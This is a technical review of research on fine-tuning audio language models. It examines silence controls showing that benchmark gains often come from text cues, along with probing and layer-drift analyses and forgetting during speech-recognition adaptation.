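If a model only learned to use sound better, its silence gain should be near zero. The table shows the audio gain and then the silence gain, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Qwen2-Audio, MMAU | Qwen2-Audio, MMAR | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMAR |
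|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.7 / 8.4 | 6.6 / 6.2 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 3.5 / 2.2 |
| RFT | 3.0 / 2.3 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 2.3 / 2.1 | 0.9 / −0.4 |
| GRPO | 14.8 / 11.2 | 7.2 / 4.9 | 8.0 / 6.7 | 3.4 / 0.7 |
| VCRL | 12.4 / 11.0 | 4.5 / 3.6 | 8.0 / 6.6 | 2.8 / 0.5 |

On MMAU, most of the improvement from fine-tuning remains when the model receives silence instead of recordings. GRPO raised Qwen2-Audio's score by 14.8 points with recordings and by 11.2 points with silence. On MMAR, the gain with silence is much smaller for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, at least with reinforcement learning.

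Subtracting the gain with silence from the gain with recordings suggests GRPO made Qwen2-Audio only 3.6 points better at using sound. That may be too low, because when the model answers more questions correctly from the text, there are fewer left on which the recording can help. Before training, the model scored 45.2% with recordings and, judging by its results in MMAU's two categories, about 29% with silence. The recordings added 16 of the 71 points it lacked with silence, or 23%. After GRPO, they added 20 of 60 points, or 33%. On this measure, the recordings became noticeably more useful, though the text still accounts for much of the higher score.

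Chen and colleagues also tested six models that other groups had fine-tuned and released. The last column shows the audio gain when the questions had no answer options.

| Released model | MMAU, audio / silence gain | MMAR, audio / silence gain | MMAU without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 23.4 / 17.2 | 17.6 / 10.1 | −0.9 |
| Audio-Reasoner | 20.5 / 18.4 | 11.8 / 9.9 | 1.3 |
| Ke-Omni-R-3B | 8.6 / 6.6 | 5.4 / 3.0 | 1.1 |
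| Ke-Omni-R-7B | 4.5 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AudioMCQ | 5.0 / 6.4 | 8.3 / 7.0 | 0.1 |
| Omni-R1 | 4.2 / 1.5 | 3.1 / 1.0 | −0.2 |

The researchers see "an identical pattern" in these models, but Omni-R1 and Ke-Omni-R-7B keep only about a third of their MMAU gain when silence replaces the audio. Both are based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which was already good at multiple-choice questions and so had less to gain from the text.

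### Training without sound

The silence test removes the recordings during evaluation, but removing them from training shows whether the model needed them to improve. *Omni-R1* (Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) tried this with GRPO and found that even training on written science questions improved accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy on the original version of MMAU test-mini.

| Training questions | Qwen2-Audio, with audio | Qwen2-Audio, without | Qwen2.5-Omni, with audio | Qwen2.5-Omni, without |
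|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 30.5 | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| Audio questions, with recordings | 63.2 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| The same questions, text only | 58.8 | 42.4 | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| Science questions, text only | 60.2 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 51.7 |

Fine-tuning on science questions raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 2.3 points, and fine-tuning on audio questions with recordings raised it by 2.7, a difference of four questions out of 1,000. Rouditchenko and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better text-based reasoning, but say that training with recordings still works better. Their models answer without writing out any reasoning, and the science questions have four options, as MMAU's do. The models may therefore have learned how to answer four-option questions rather than how to reason.

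Text-only training can also lower perception scores. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT and then GRPO on text reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's average on perception tests. A shorter stage of training with sound and video then raised the average above its original level.

Chen and colleagues replaced every training recording with silence of the same length and then tested the models on real recordings. GRPO training on silence still raised Qwen2-Audio's MMAU score by 7.6 points, about half of the 14.8 points gained by training on real recordings. On MMAR, the gain was 2.1 points with silent training recordings and 7.2 with real ones.

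These results show that a model can improve substantially without any audio in its training. Real recordings added another 7.2 points on MMAU and 5.1 on MMAR, but this extra gain may not all come from better use of sound. With silence, the model gets fewer training questions right, so more groups may consist entirely of wrong replies and provide no training signal. Training on recordings from other questions, with the share of correct replies held constant, would be a fairer comparison.

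### Learning to choose an option

A model can learn to name one of the options without hearing any sound. GRPO reduced the share of Qwen2-Audio's MMAU replies that were invalid (matching none of the options) from 17.2% to 7.6%. The share that chose a wrong option fell less, from 37.6% to 32.4%.

Fewer invalid replies can explain only part of the gain. Before training, 54.6% of Qwen2-Audio's valid replies were correct. If GRPO had only reduced the invalid replies and left accuracy on valid replies unchanged, the score would have risen by about 5 points. It rose by 14.8 points because accuracy on valid replies also increased, to 64.9%. The model became better at choosing between the options, whether it used the sound or the text to do so.

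Part of the gain with silence may also come from better-formed answers. Qwen2-Audio scored 38.8% with silence and no further training in tests by He and colleagues, close to the 40% that Chen and colleagues found after GRPO. A different prompt or grading method might therefore have produced much of the 11.2-point gain without fine-tuning.

A correction can be misleading, as with a ten-second clip of someone whistling a tune. The question offers four nursery rhymes. Qwen2-Audio chose "London Bridge Is Falling Down" before GRPO and the correct answer, "Mary Had a Little Lamb", afterward. But the trained model gave the same answer to silence. Without the options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

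Chen and colleagues then asked the trained model to name the tune, wording the question six ways. It answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" whenever the question mentioned a nursery rhyme or children's song, and never otherwise, whether it was given the recording or silence. The wording therefore determined the free-form reply. This doesn't explain why the model picked "Mary Had a Little Lamb" from the list, but the sound can't have been necessary for that choice.

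### Does strict grading hide real improvement?

Without answer options, GRPO's audio gain for Qwen2-Audio on MMAU shrank from 14.8 points to 2.3. Training on questions without options produced a gain of only 2.0 points, so a mismatch between training and testing doesn't seem to be the cause. Chen and colleagues conclude that the improvements depend heavily on the options.

The free-form test may be too insensitive to support such a strong conclusion. Before training, Qwen2-Audio scored 45.2% with options and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 63.1%, but both scored 27.1% without options. Either Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's 18-point lead also came entirely from handling options better, or the free-form test barely detects differences in how well models use sound. In the second case, a real improvement from fine-tuning would also look smaller on the free-form test.

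The grading rules could cause this. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, compares each reply with the reference answer and rejects broader replies. If the answer is "dog", it should reject "an animal", even though recognising an animal can be enough to choose "dog" from a list. A model that learned to distinguish animals from machines would improve on the multiple-choice test but not on the free-form one. Chen and colleagues don't compare the grader's verdicts with human ones. They could keep the free-form question but have the grader match each reply to the closest option, which would give credit for partial recognition without showing the options to the model being tested.

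They also traced individual corrections, meaning questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right. They left out those that the original model answered correctly with silence or without options. For GRPO on Qwen2-Audio, this left 122 MMAU questions:

| | Still correct without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| **Still correct with silence** | 5 | 48 |
| **Wrong with silence** | 7 | 62 |

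Of the 122 corrections, 69 were lost when silence replaced the recording, so more than half seem to have needed the sound. Only seven of those 69 stayed correct without the answer options, though no other combination of model, method and benchmark had more. Some of the other 62 may have been lucky guesses, while in others the model may have used the sound to choose between options without being able to name the answer itself.

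The researchers acknowledge that two base models, six released models and two benchmarks are a limited sample, and that other models may behave differently. Their results are strong evidence that MMAU gains should be checked against a silence control, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning rarely improves how models use sound.

### Training on questions that need the recording

One possible remedy is to train only on questions that models can't answer from the text. He and colleagues built AudioMCQ, a set of 571,118 questions, and gave each question to three models with silence instead of the recording. They classified the 54.8% of questions that at least two models answered correctly as weakly dependent on audio, and the rest as strongly dependent. The model version that Chen and colleagues tested was trained with SFT on both kinds of question and then with GRPO on the strongly dependent ones.

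This model scored 67.0% on MMAR, compared with 56.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni before training. GRPO on strongly dependent questions also raised scores on the parts of MMAU, MMAR and MMSU that passed the same filter. He and colleagues see this as a substantial gain in perception.

Yet the AudioMCQ model gained more on MMAU with silence (6.4 points) than with recordings (5.0). The filter can only remove questions whose textual cues the three models already exploit. Training may teach a model new cues, and the SFT stage also included the weakly dependent questions. The model didn't necessarily become worse at using sound, since by the same calculation as for Qwen2-Audio, the recordings recovered about 38% of the points it missed with silence before training and 41% afterwards. Testing the trained model with silence on the filtered questions would show whether its gains there come from the sound.

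Filtering the training questions more strictly brought little improvement. *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors* (Nam, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni mainly on questions that the model answered correctly with the right recording but not with an empty or mismatched one. On 1,607 questions chosen to require listening, accuracy rose from 65.90% to 66.02%, or to 67.27% when a second program interpreted unclear replies. In the second count, the fine-tuned model corrected 130 errors and made 108 new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two repeat runs scored below the original model.

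### Counting beeps

Other training tasks can't be answered from the text alone. In *SpectCount*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) trained models to count between one and ten short beeps in 30 seconds of faint noise. The beeps varied in pitch, length and loudness. The instruction was always the same, so the models could get the number only from the sound.

Audio Flamingo 3's score on MMAU test-mini rose from 73.9% to 78.4%, with clear gains on chords, rhythm and speech sounds, but it got worse at counting speakers. Qwen2-Audio improved from 40.1% to 45.7% on MMAR. These gains can't come from learning which options are usually correct in audio benchmarks, since the training included no audio benchmarks. They could still come partly from changes in how the models reply, as with the science questions, and Kim and colleagues report no silence test. The size of Audio Flamingo 3's gain is also uncertain,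 because it gained only 1.4 points on the other 9,000 MMAU questions, which Kim and colleagues used to select the best version of the model.

*Audio-R1* (Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2026) used similar tasks, including putting three shuffled segments of a recording in order. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on that task from 27.3% to 59.7% (chance is 25%), and its average on MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro by 4.0 points. SFT on the same data did about as well across the three training tasks but raised the benchmark average by only 1.5 points. Better performance on tasks that require listening therefore doesn't explain the whole benchmark gain. GRPO may also have made the model better at working through multiple-choice questions, which a silence test could check.

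### What a higher score says about the representations

A gain that depends on sound can occur without any change to the audio encoder. Jeong and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, as did Nam, so it produced the same vectors for each recording before and after training, and any improvement had to come from later parts of the model. Kim and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3 reached 77.0% when they trained only the language model and 75.2% when they trained only the encoder. The encoder-only gain of 1.3 points over the original model is within sampling error for 1,000 questions.

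If fine-tuning raises a model's score a lot with the original recordings but only a little when silence replaces them, that is evidence that the model uses recordings better, whether or not the encoder's output changed. Representations can also change without improving the score, as they did when Koduru and colleagues retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector.

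## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Researchers run the same recordings through a model before and after fine-tuning and compare the hidden states to find which parts have changed. The size of a difference is not a reliable measure of how much it matters.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The simplest measure is the cosine distance between the two versions' hidden states for the same recording, at the same layer and position:

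drift = 1 − cos(h_before, h_after)

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector to every hidden state at the last layer, perpendicular to those states and a quarter as long. The drift is then 1 − 1/√(1 + 0.25²), or 0.03. CKA would still be 1 because it ignores a uniform shift. But if the added vector points along the output head's row for "dog", the model becomes more likely to answer "dog" to every recording. This change can't be detected from either number, and a drift of 0.03 can't be converted into a CKA score.

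A second design is to train new probes on the fine-tuned model. If a probe for barking scored 70% before fine-tuning and a new one scores 95% afterwards, barks have become easier to detect from the hidden states. But the new probe may use a different direction from the old one. Applying the old probe to the new states would show whether the old direction still carries the information.

In the third design, a researcher combines layers 1 to n of the original model with the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one, tests this hybrid, and repeats the test for every n and with the two models' roles reversed. If the original model performs as well as the fine-tuned one once its last two layers are replaced with the fine-tuned versions, the changes in those two layers are enough to produce the improvement. A failed hybrid is harder to interpret. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 10 rotate its output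 by 90 degrees and layer 11 rotate it back. The fine-tuned model gives the same answers as the original, but a hybrid with only one of these fine-tuned layers fails because nothing cancels the rotation.

### Nine acoustic changes

*VocalGrad* tests whether models notice which way a sound is changing. It uses 100 recordings of people reading sentences and varies one property over the course of each: speaking speed, pitch, volume, distortion, roughness, background noise, echo, clarity or vibration. The property rises or falls at one of three strengths and along one of four time courses, such as a steady slope or a sudden jump. This gives 24 versions of each recording for each property, or 21,600 clips in total. The prompt asks only whether the property increases or decreases.

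Human listeners answered 94.4% of a sample correctly. The best of five models, Kimi-Audio, scored 51.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models gave nearly the same answer to everything. Audio Flamingo 3 answered "increase" for less than 1% of the clips and Step-Audio 2 mini for 87%. Rewording the question about pitch changed how often Kimi-Audio chose the rising option, from 0.1% to 40.1% of clips, but its accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 51.5%. Adding four labelled recordings to the prompt didn't help much either, so the models probably don't fail just because they misunderstand the question.

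For each property, the researchers trained linear probes on 12,000 further clips from other speakers. They averaged the audio positions within 16 segments of each clip and joined the averages, which preserves the order that a single average would lose. They also probed the position that produces the answer, at every decoder layer.

The researchers describe two failure modes. For volume, noise and roughness, the probes were almost perfect even at the last layer, so the model had the information but didn't use it in its answers. For other properties, such as pitch and speaking speed, the information had reached the answer position by about layer 5 but became harder to read in later layers. The researchers suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that volume can be judged from any short stretch of audio, while speed requires comparing longer ones.

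The second failure mode is only partial. In Kimi-Audio, probe accuracy at the answer position averaged 93.1% at layer 1, 88.8% at layer 10 and 85.5% at layer 25 of 28. If these averages cover all nine properties and accuracy on three of the properties is close to 100%, the other six still average about 78% at layer 25. The model's answers on those six were close to chance, so it left much of the information about them unused too.

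### Training the output head or the whole model

The researchers then fine-tuned Kimi-Audio with LoRA on one property at a time, applying it either to the output head alone or to all linear layers. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the nine properties.

| Property | Listeners | Original model | Output head trained | All linear layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 100.0 | 50.5 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
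| Background noise | 100.0 | 56.5 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Pitch | 84.7 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 98.7 |
| Distortion | 86.0 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 88.5 |
| Clarity | 90.7 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 87.0 |
| Vibration | 99.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 | 99.2 |

Training the head amounts to fitting a probe on the last hidden state, much like retraining the answer letters in the experiment by Jo and colleagues. It worked well for volume and noise, which fits the first failure mode. For pitch, the earlier layers had to change as well. Fine-tuning "all linear layers" together doesn't show which of them mattered.

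The last hidden state may have contained the information needed for the last four properties despite the poor results, because the head was trained on each clip only once, while the probes were trained on each clip 200 times. The head-only models averaged 55% on these properties, compared with an estimated 78% for probes at layer 25. Some of that difference could come from the layers between layer 25 and the head, and some from too little training. The result also depends on the model, since MiMo-Audio reached 77.5% on vibration with only its head trained.

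The near-perfect scores in the last column also call for some caution. On pitch, the fine-tuned model did better than the listeners. The same software altered the training and test clips, so the model may have learned to detect traces of pitch-shifting.

Training on these clips didn't improve emotion recognition in natural conversation. On conversational recordings with seven emotions, Kimi-Audio's average F1 was 41.3% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after training on volume and 34.2% after training on pitch. Whatever the pitch-trained model had learned about pitch, its preferences between answers had shifted, and it labelled as joyful about a quarter of the clips that the original model had labelled neutral.

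### Shared directions and reversed answers

Fine-tuning on one property also changed how Kimi-Audio represented the others. To measure this, the researchers computed a direction for each property c, using the answer position's hidden states:

d_c = (average for rising clips − average for falling clips) / length of this difference

They compared these directions across all 36 pairs of properties. At layer 28, the average absolute cosine similarity was 0.205 in the original model, 0.729 after training on volume and 0.682 after training on pitch. The directions became much closer to parallel, but many pairs pointed opposite ways, so the average signed similarity was only −0.095 after training on volume and 0.116 after training on pitch.

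Better probe scores on untrained properties did not always improve the answers, possibly because changes in different properties can move the hidden state in opposite directions. Suppose that after training on volume, rising volume moves the hidden state towards "increase", while rising echo moves it the opposite way. A new probe trained on echo labels learns the reversed rule and scores 100%. The model still applies the rule it learned for volume, so it answers "decrease" when the echo grows and gets every clip wrong. The researchers did find answer accuracies well below 50% on some untrained properties.

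This explanation doesn't cover every case. After training on pitch, probes for speaking speed were nearly perfect at the last layer, yet the direction for speed was still weakly aligned with several of the other directions. The model may represent speed along a direction that has little effect on the scores for "increase" and "decrease", or its cutoff between the two answers may be in the wrong place. The paper doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

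The alignment also appeared at different depths for volume and pitch. After training on volume, the average absolute similarity was already 0.490 at layer 10, compared with 0.153 in the original model. After training on pitch, it was 0.231 at layer 15 and rose to 0.709 at layer 20. Training the head alone had been nearly enough for volume, yet training every layer on volume produced the alignment at an earlier layer than training on pitch did. So fine-tuning can change a layer even when the task hardly requires that change.

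### ParaBridge: almost no change before the last two layers

A child who asks how to use a kitchen knife should get a more careful reply than an adult. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni seldom makes such adjustments, but does so more often when the prompt includes a reminder to pay attention to the voice and the background. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained the model to respond as if the reminder were there even when it isn't. The model writes a reply without the reminder, and training then moves its probabilities for each next word closer to those it gives with the reminder.

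On VoxSafeBench, which tests whether a model adjusts its replies to such cues, the score rose from 14.6% to 40.3%. The reminder alone had raised it to 29.0%. Accuracy on MMSU's questions about perceiving paralinguistic information was 53.1% before training and 53.0% after. When requests had the same words but a harmless cue, such as an adult's voice, the trained model gave false alarms 3.4% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the original model with the reminder, so it had not simply become more cautious about certain words.

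The researchers added LoRA matrices to all 48 decoder layers, so training could have changed any of them. They compared the two versions on 600 held-out recordings. CKA stayed above 0.998 through layer 46, then fell to 0.966 at layer 47 and 0.907 at layer 48. They conclude that training mainly adjusted the readout from existing audio representations.

If the output head stayed the same, the replies could change only if the last hidden state did, so some change at layer 48 was unavoidable. The small change before layer 47 is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the earlier layers contributed nothing. A CKA of 0.998 is compatible with a uniform shift or a slight difference that the last two layers amplify. Giving the original model only the trained versions of layers 47 and 48 would test this directly. If the VoxSafeBench score stayed near 40%, the conclusion about the readout would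 be hard to dispute.

### Audio-DeepThinker: middle layers change in the second stage

Reinforcement learning had a different effect on another version of Qwen3-Omni, which normally answers without writing out its reasoning. *Audio-DeepThinker* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained this version with rewards for correct answers and for reasoning that resembled a reference text. The first training stage used 39,412 questions, mostly about environmental sound. The second used 29,483 harder questions with a more even mix of speech, sound and music. Accuracy on MMAR rose from 70.1% to 74.0%, and accuracy on its music questions rose by 6.8 points.

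In the first stage, the cosine distance grew with depth, from about 0.025 at layer 4 to 0.040 at layer 40 and 0.061 at layer 47. In the second stage, the distance was again largest at layer 47, at about 0.049, but it also rose to 0.035–0.040 around layers 20 to 24. The researchers think harder recordings require changes in how the middle layers process acoustic detail.

That is possible, but besides the difficulty of the recordings, the two stages differed in their mix of audio, and the second had more questions that require reasoning and fewer kinds of reward. Training on the second set of questions with the first stage's rewards would show whether the questions alone cause the change in the middle layers. These figures also don't show that *Audio-DeepThinker* changed the model more than *ParaBridge* did, because one study measured cosine distance and the other CKA.

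The researchers also compared the weights before and after fine-tuning. Each layer of this decoder contains 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gate that chooses which of them process each position. In the first stage, the gate's weights at layer 45 changed by about 0.18% of their original size and the experts' weights by about 0.06%. The researchers conclude that training changed the routing between experts rather than the knowledge stored in them. But at the first layer, the experts changed more (0.11%) than the gate (0.03%). The experts also contain far more weights, so a smaller relative change could affect the output as much or more. Restoring the original gates while keeping the new experts would show how much of the improvement depends on routing.

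### Collapse, repair and drift

Comparing a model only before and after fine-tuning misses what happens during training. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked three speech models, Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM, while fine-tuning them on 250,000 recordings to transcribe five Chinese dialects. They froze the encoder and projector and trained only the text decoder, at three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. They measured the character error rate on the dialects and on standard Mandarin, which the models could already transcribe.

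At the middle learning rate, 0.0001, errors on both the dialects and Mandarin rose sharply within the first few of the 391 updates. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered and learned the dialects, but they stayed worse at Mandarin than before. MiMo-Audio never recovered. At 0.001, all three models failed permanently. At 0.00001, FireRed-LLM improved smoothly on the dialects and hardly changed on Mandarin, while the other two had a mild early setback and lost some accuracy permanently. The training loss, which developers usually monitor, barely showed how severe the collapses were.

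To locate the damage, the researchers swapped layers between the original model and its version after each of the first ten updates. During a collapse, many hybrids made far more errors than the original model. The depth at which the two versions were least compatible varied between models and between updates, so no fixed group of layers was responsible. By the tenth update, when the models that recovered were improving, the old and new layers generally worked better together. At the highest learning rate, no group of original layers could restore recognition.

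A model can forget Mandarin without first going through the early collapse. To test whether the collapse causes the later forgetting, the researchers trained a second copy of Qwen3-ASR and of FireRed-LLM. Each copy kept its original weights for the first ten steps. It then followed scaled-down updates from the first run, while its own updates gradually took over until step 70. The copies avoided the sharp collapse, but their Mandarin errors later rose towards the level of the first run.

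The experiment doesn't rule out that the collapse contributes to forgetting. The second copy received updates from a model that had just collapsed, and those updates may have passed on some of the damage. A cleaner test would avoid the collapse by raising the learning rate gradually from zero. With the smaller learning rate, Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM made about as few dialect errors as with the middle rate and forgot less Mandarin, so learning the dialects doesn't require as much forgetting as the middle rate caused.

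### Whisper on medical and Pacific-language speech

Two studies of Whisper-Small trained the encoder as well. In *Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis*, Kahali, Bose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model first on English medical phrases and then on English and German together. They measured drift in the encoder on 100 English recordings. The first step lowered cosine similarity to as little as 0.906 and CKA to as little as 0.946, with the lowest values in upper layers. After the second step, both measures were at least 0.988 in every layer.

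The researchers conclude that the second step largely preserved the adapted representations. But they measured the drift from this step only on English recordings, so the result gives little information about how the encoder's processing of German changed. The German word error rate was 63.0% before any fine-tuning, rose after the English step, and fell to 53.9% after the second step, on a test set of only 38 recordings. The decoder could also change, so some of the improvement may have come from there.

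The researchers also refitted probes after each step. Probes that distinguished medical from general speech, or English from German, were almost perfect throughout, so they couldn't show any change. A third probe was trained to predict from the encoder which recordings Whisper would transcribe badly. Its best F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.62 and then to 0.56, close to chance. The researchers suggest that errors became less predictable from the encoder as transcription improved. But the labels also changed at each step, because they re-ranked the recordings by the new model's errors. With fewer errors overall, the difference between the best and worst thirds may have become too small to detect with 66 recordings.

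Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, adapted Whisper-Small to Bislama, Nafsan and Lelepa. For Bislama and Nafsan, the encoder changed most in its later layers. For Lelepa, it changed a lot in the early layers, which the researchers attribute to basic acoustic differences from Whisper's training data. They call the drift severe, but they rescaled each language's drift curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show where the encoder changed most but not by how much.

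In another experiment, they trained only one part of the model at a time. The table gives error rates in percent after training on Lelepa.

| Part trained | Lelepa, character errors | English, word errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.7 |
| Encoder and decoder, all weights | 27.3 | 26.2 |
| Encoder and decoder, LoRA | 28.4 | 21.2 |
| Encoder only, LoRA | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| Decoder only, LoRA | 34.7 | 18.3 |

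Another table in the paper lists 18.9% for English after LoRA on both parts, so the differences between some rows are uncertain. The last two rows differ by much more. Training only the decoder preserved most of the model's English but taught it less Lelepa, and training only the encoder did the reverse. With the decoder frozen, the encoder must do all the adapting, which may be why English performance declined more than when both parts could change.

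LoRA limits its correction to a few directions, but that correction can still undo a skill the model learned earlier. When a model was trained with LoRA on Nafsan and then on Lelepa, its word error rate on Nafsan rose from 53.2% to 84.4%. With full fine-tuning, the Nafsan error rate stayed at about 46%, but the model learned Lelepa less well, with an error rate of 83.7% compared with 68.6% for LoRA.

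### Readout or representation

What fine-tuning changes depends partly on which weights researchers train. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* froze the encoder and projector, so all the forgetting came from the decoder.

When training can update all of a model's weights, an adjustment near the output seems to be enough if the last layers already separate the relevant sounds. The best evidence comes from volume and background noise in Kimi-Audio, where training the head alone nearly solved both tasks. The result for Qwen3-Omni's replies to children also suggests this, but it relies on a similarity measure without a layer swap. Changes to the audio representation seem more likely when the sounds differ from those in the encoder's training, as with Lelepa, though a drift curve alone doesn't show that the changes in early layers were necessary.

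It is still unclear how these patterns differ between speech, environmental sound and music. Five of these six studies trained models on speech, and the drift curves for *Audio-DeepThinker* combine all three kinds of audio. Researchers could test for differences by fine-tuning separate copies of one model on equal amounts of speech, environmental sound and music, using the same method and number of updates. They could then measure each copy's drift on all three kinds of recording and swap its layers with the original's to see whether learning about music changes earlier layers than learning about a speaker's tone.
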